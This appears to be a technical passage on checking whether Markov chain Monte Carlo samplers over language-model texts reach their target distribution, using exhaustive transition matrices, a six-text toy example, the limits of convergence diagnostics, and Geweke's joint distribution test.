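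A proposal probability belongs to a pair of texts, so the program cannot store it with a single text (own derivation). It needs a new estimate of the ratio at each step, and the sampler can still be exact if the estimates for a move and its reverse are compatible. *Markov chain Monte Carlo without evaluating the target* (Yuan and Wang, 2024) gives a sufficient condition for estimates of the target ratio. The condition is that, for every possible value of the extra random draw, the estimate equals the target ratio times the probability of that draw in the reverse move, divided by its probability in the forward move.

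### Listing every text

To find out whether a program samples from its target, one can shrink the problem until a computer can list every possible text. With ten words and at most four words per text, there are 11,110 texts. For each text, the test works out the probability of moving to every other text in one step. These numbers form the transition matrix P, and the stationary distribution ν solves the linear equations

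ν(x') = Σ ν(x) · P(x→x') for every x', with Σ ν(x) = 1

One then compares ν with π. If the equations have more than one solution, the chain's long-run behaviour depends on where it starts. Proposals that cannot be reversed may cause this.

In this example (own derivation), a text has one or two words, each either a or b. The target gives each of the six possible texts a probability of 1/6. The sampler proposes an insertion or a deletion with equal probability. To insert, it picks a slot uniformly and draws a with probability 0.8 or b with probability 0.2. To delete, it picks a word uniformly. It rejects any proposal with no words or three words.

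From a, the sampler proposes aa with probability 1/2 · 0.8 = 0.4, since inserting a in either slot gives the same text. From aa, it proposes a with probability 1/2. The correct rule accepts every insertion that stays within the length limit, and accepts the deletion of a word with the probability that an insertion would draw that word. The move from a to aa then has probability 0.4, and the move back has probability 1/2 · 0.8 = 0.4, so they balance. The other pairs balance too, so the correct program's stationary distribution is exactly the target. The table shows two faulty programs. The first leaves out the probability of the inserted word. The second makes the mistake described earlier, comparing one insertion with both deletions when a word is doubled.

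| Text | Target | Word probability left out | Both deletions counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.167 | 0.40 | 0.125 |
| b | 0.167 | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| aa | 0.167 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| ab | 0.167 | 0.08 | 0.125 |
| ba | 0.167 | 0.08 | 0.125 |
| bb | 0.167 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

Checking detailed balance for each pair of states also helps locate the fault. In the second program, detailed balance fails only between a and aa and between b and bb, which suggests that the fault is in how the program handles repeated words.

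The matrix must come from the choices that the sampling code makes. If the test computes it with the same function for q that the acceptance rule uses, a mistake in that function affects both, and the test may miss it. One way to avoid this is to replace the random number generator with a routine that runs the code through every possible outcome and records the probability of each. The small language model in the test should also give words unequal probabilities. If the sampler above drew a and b with equal probabilities, a program that put the wrong word's probability into the acceptance ratio would still sample from the target and pass (own derivation).

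A small test cannot reveal errors that arise only at full size, such as those caused by retokenization. If the test has no prompt, it also cannot reveal that the full sampler mistakenly includes the prompt in the length count.

### Why convergence checks miss the error

The usual checks on a Markov chain test whether it has settled, so they can miss a chain that has fully settled on the wrong distribution. Acceptance rates can even make the faulty program look better, as shown earlier. In the six-text example, leaving out the word probability raises the share of steps that change the text from 33% to 50% (own calculation).

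A trace plot shows some quantity, such as the reward or the length, at each step. If the curve stops drifting and fluctuates around a steady level, the chain has probably settled, but the plot doesn't show where that level should be. Starting several chains from different texts does not reveal the error either, because they all use the same faulty rule and converge to the same wrong distribution.

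The Gelman-Rubin statistic measures this agreement by comparing the variation between chains with the variation within them. Values close to 1 mean the chains look alike. Dorman and colleagues discard samples for which it is 1.1 or more. This sensibly removes chains that have not converged, but a chain with a missing proposal ratio could easily pass. They also plot their estimates alongside the frequencies in about four million ordinary samples from the model. Those samples do not depend on the acceptance rule, so the comparison can expose a wrong target, at least for texts common enough to appear among them.

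### Geweke's joint distribution test

In 2004 the econometrician John Geweke published a test that uses the same idea and works for models of realistic size. It was designed for Bayesian samplers, which draw unknown parameters given some data. The test simulates parameters and data together in two ways. The first draws parameters from the prior and then data from the model. The second starts with such a pair and alternates between running the sampler on the parameters, given the current data, and drawing new data, given the current parameters. If the sampler is correct, both ways produce the same joint distribution. The test checks whether the averages of several quantities differ between the two by more than chance allows.

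For a reward-tilted target, a simulated verdict can serve as the data in the test (own derivation). If no reward exceeds r_max and a simulated judge approves each text x with probability exp((r(x) − r_max)/β), then the approved texts among those drawn from the language model p follow the reward-tilted distribution exactly.

1. Draw a text from p and a verdict for it.
2. Run the sampler for some steps. If the verdict was approval, use the reward-tilted target. If not, use p times the probability of disapproval.
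3. Draw a new verdict for the resulting text, and return to step 2.

If the program is correct, the text has distribution p at every stage, so its average length, reward and number of repeated words should match those of fresh samples from p. The test works best with a large β, because with a small β the judge may approve almost nothing, and the test would barely check the target of interest.

The simplest version sets all rewards equal, so the target is p itself. In the earlier example of suffix resampling with answers of 50 and 500 tokens, omitting the length ratio raised the share of long answers from 50% to 81% after 128 steps. With 200 independent chains, that share would typically vary by about 3.5 percentage points by chance, so the error would be obvious (own calculation). But a test with equal rewards would not detect a mistake in how the program uses the reward or β.

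The test needs only samples, not proposal probabilities, so it also works for prompted rewriters whose interface returns only text. For the sampler that rewrites mathematics problems, one could draw new problems from the frozen model, rewrite each five times while accepting every rewrite, and compare the results with another set of new problems from the model. If the rewritten problems have more conditions, the rewriter is not reversible with respect to p, and the reward-only acceptance rule loses its justification. A match would not prove the rule correct, because a rewriter that cycles through problems in one direction can preserve p without satisfying detailed balance (own derivation).
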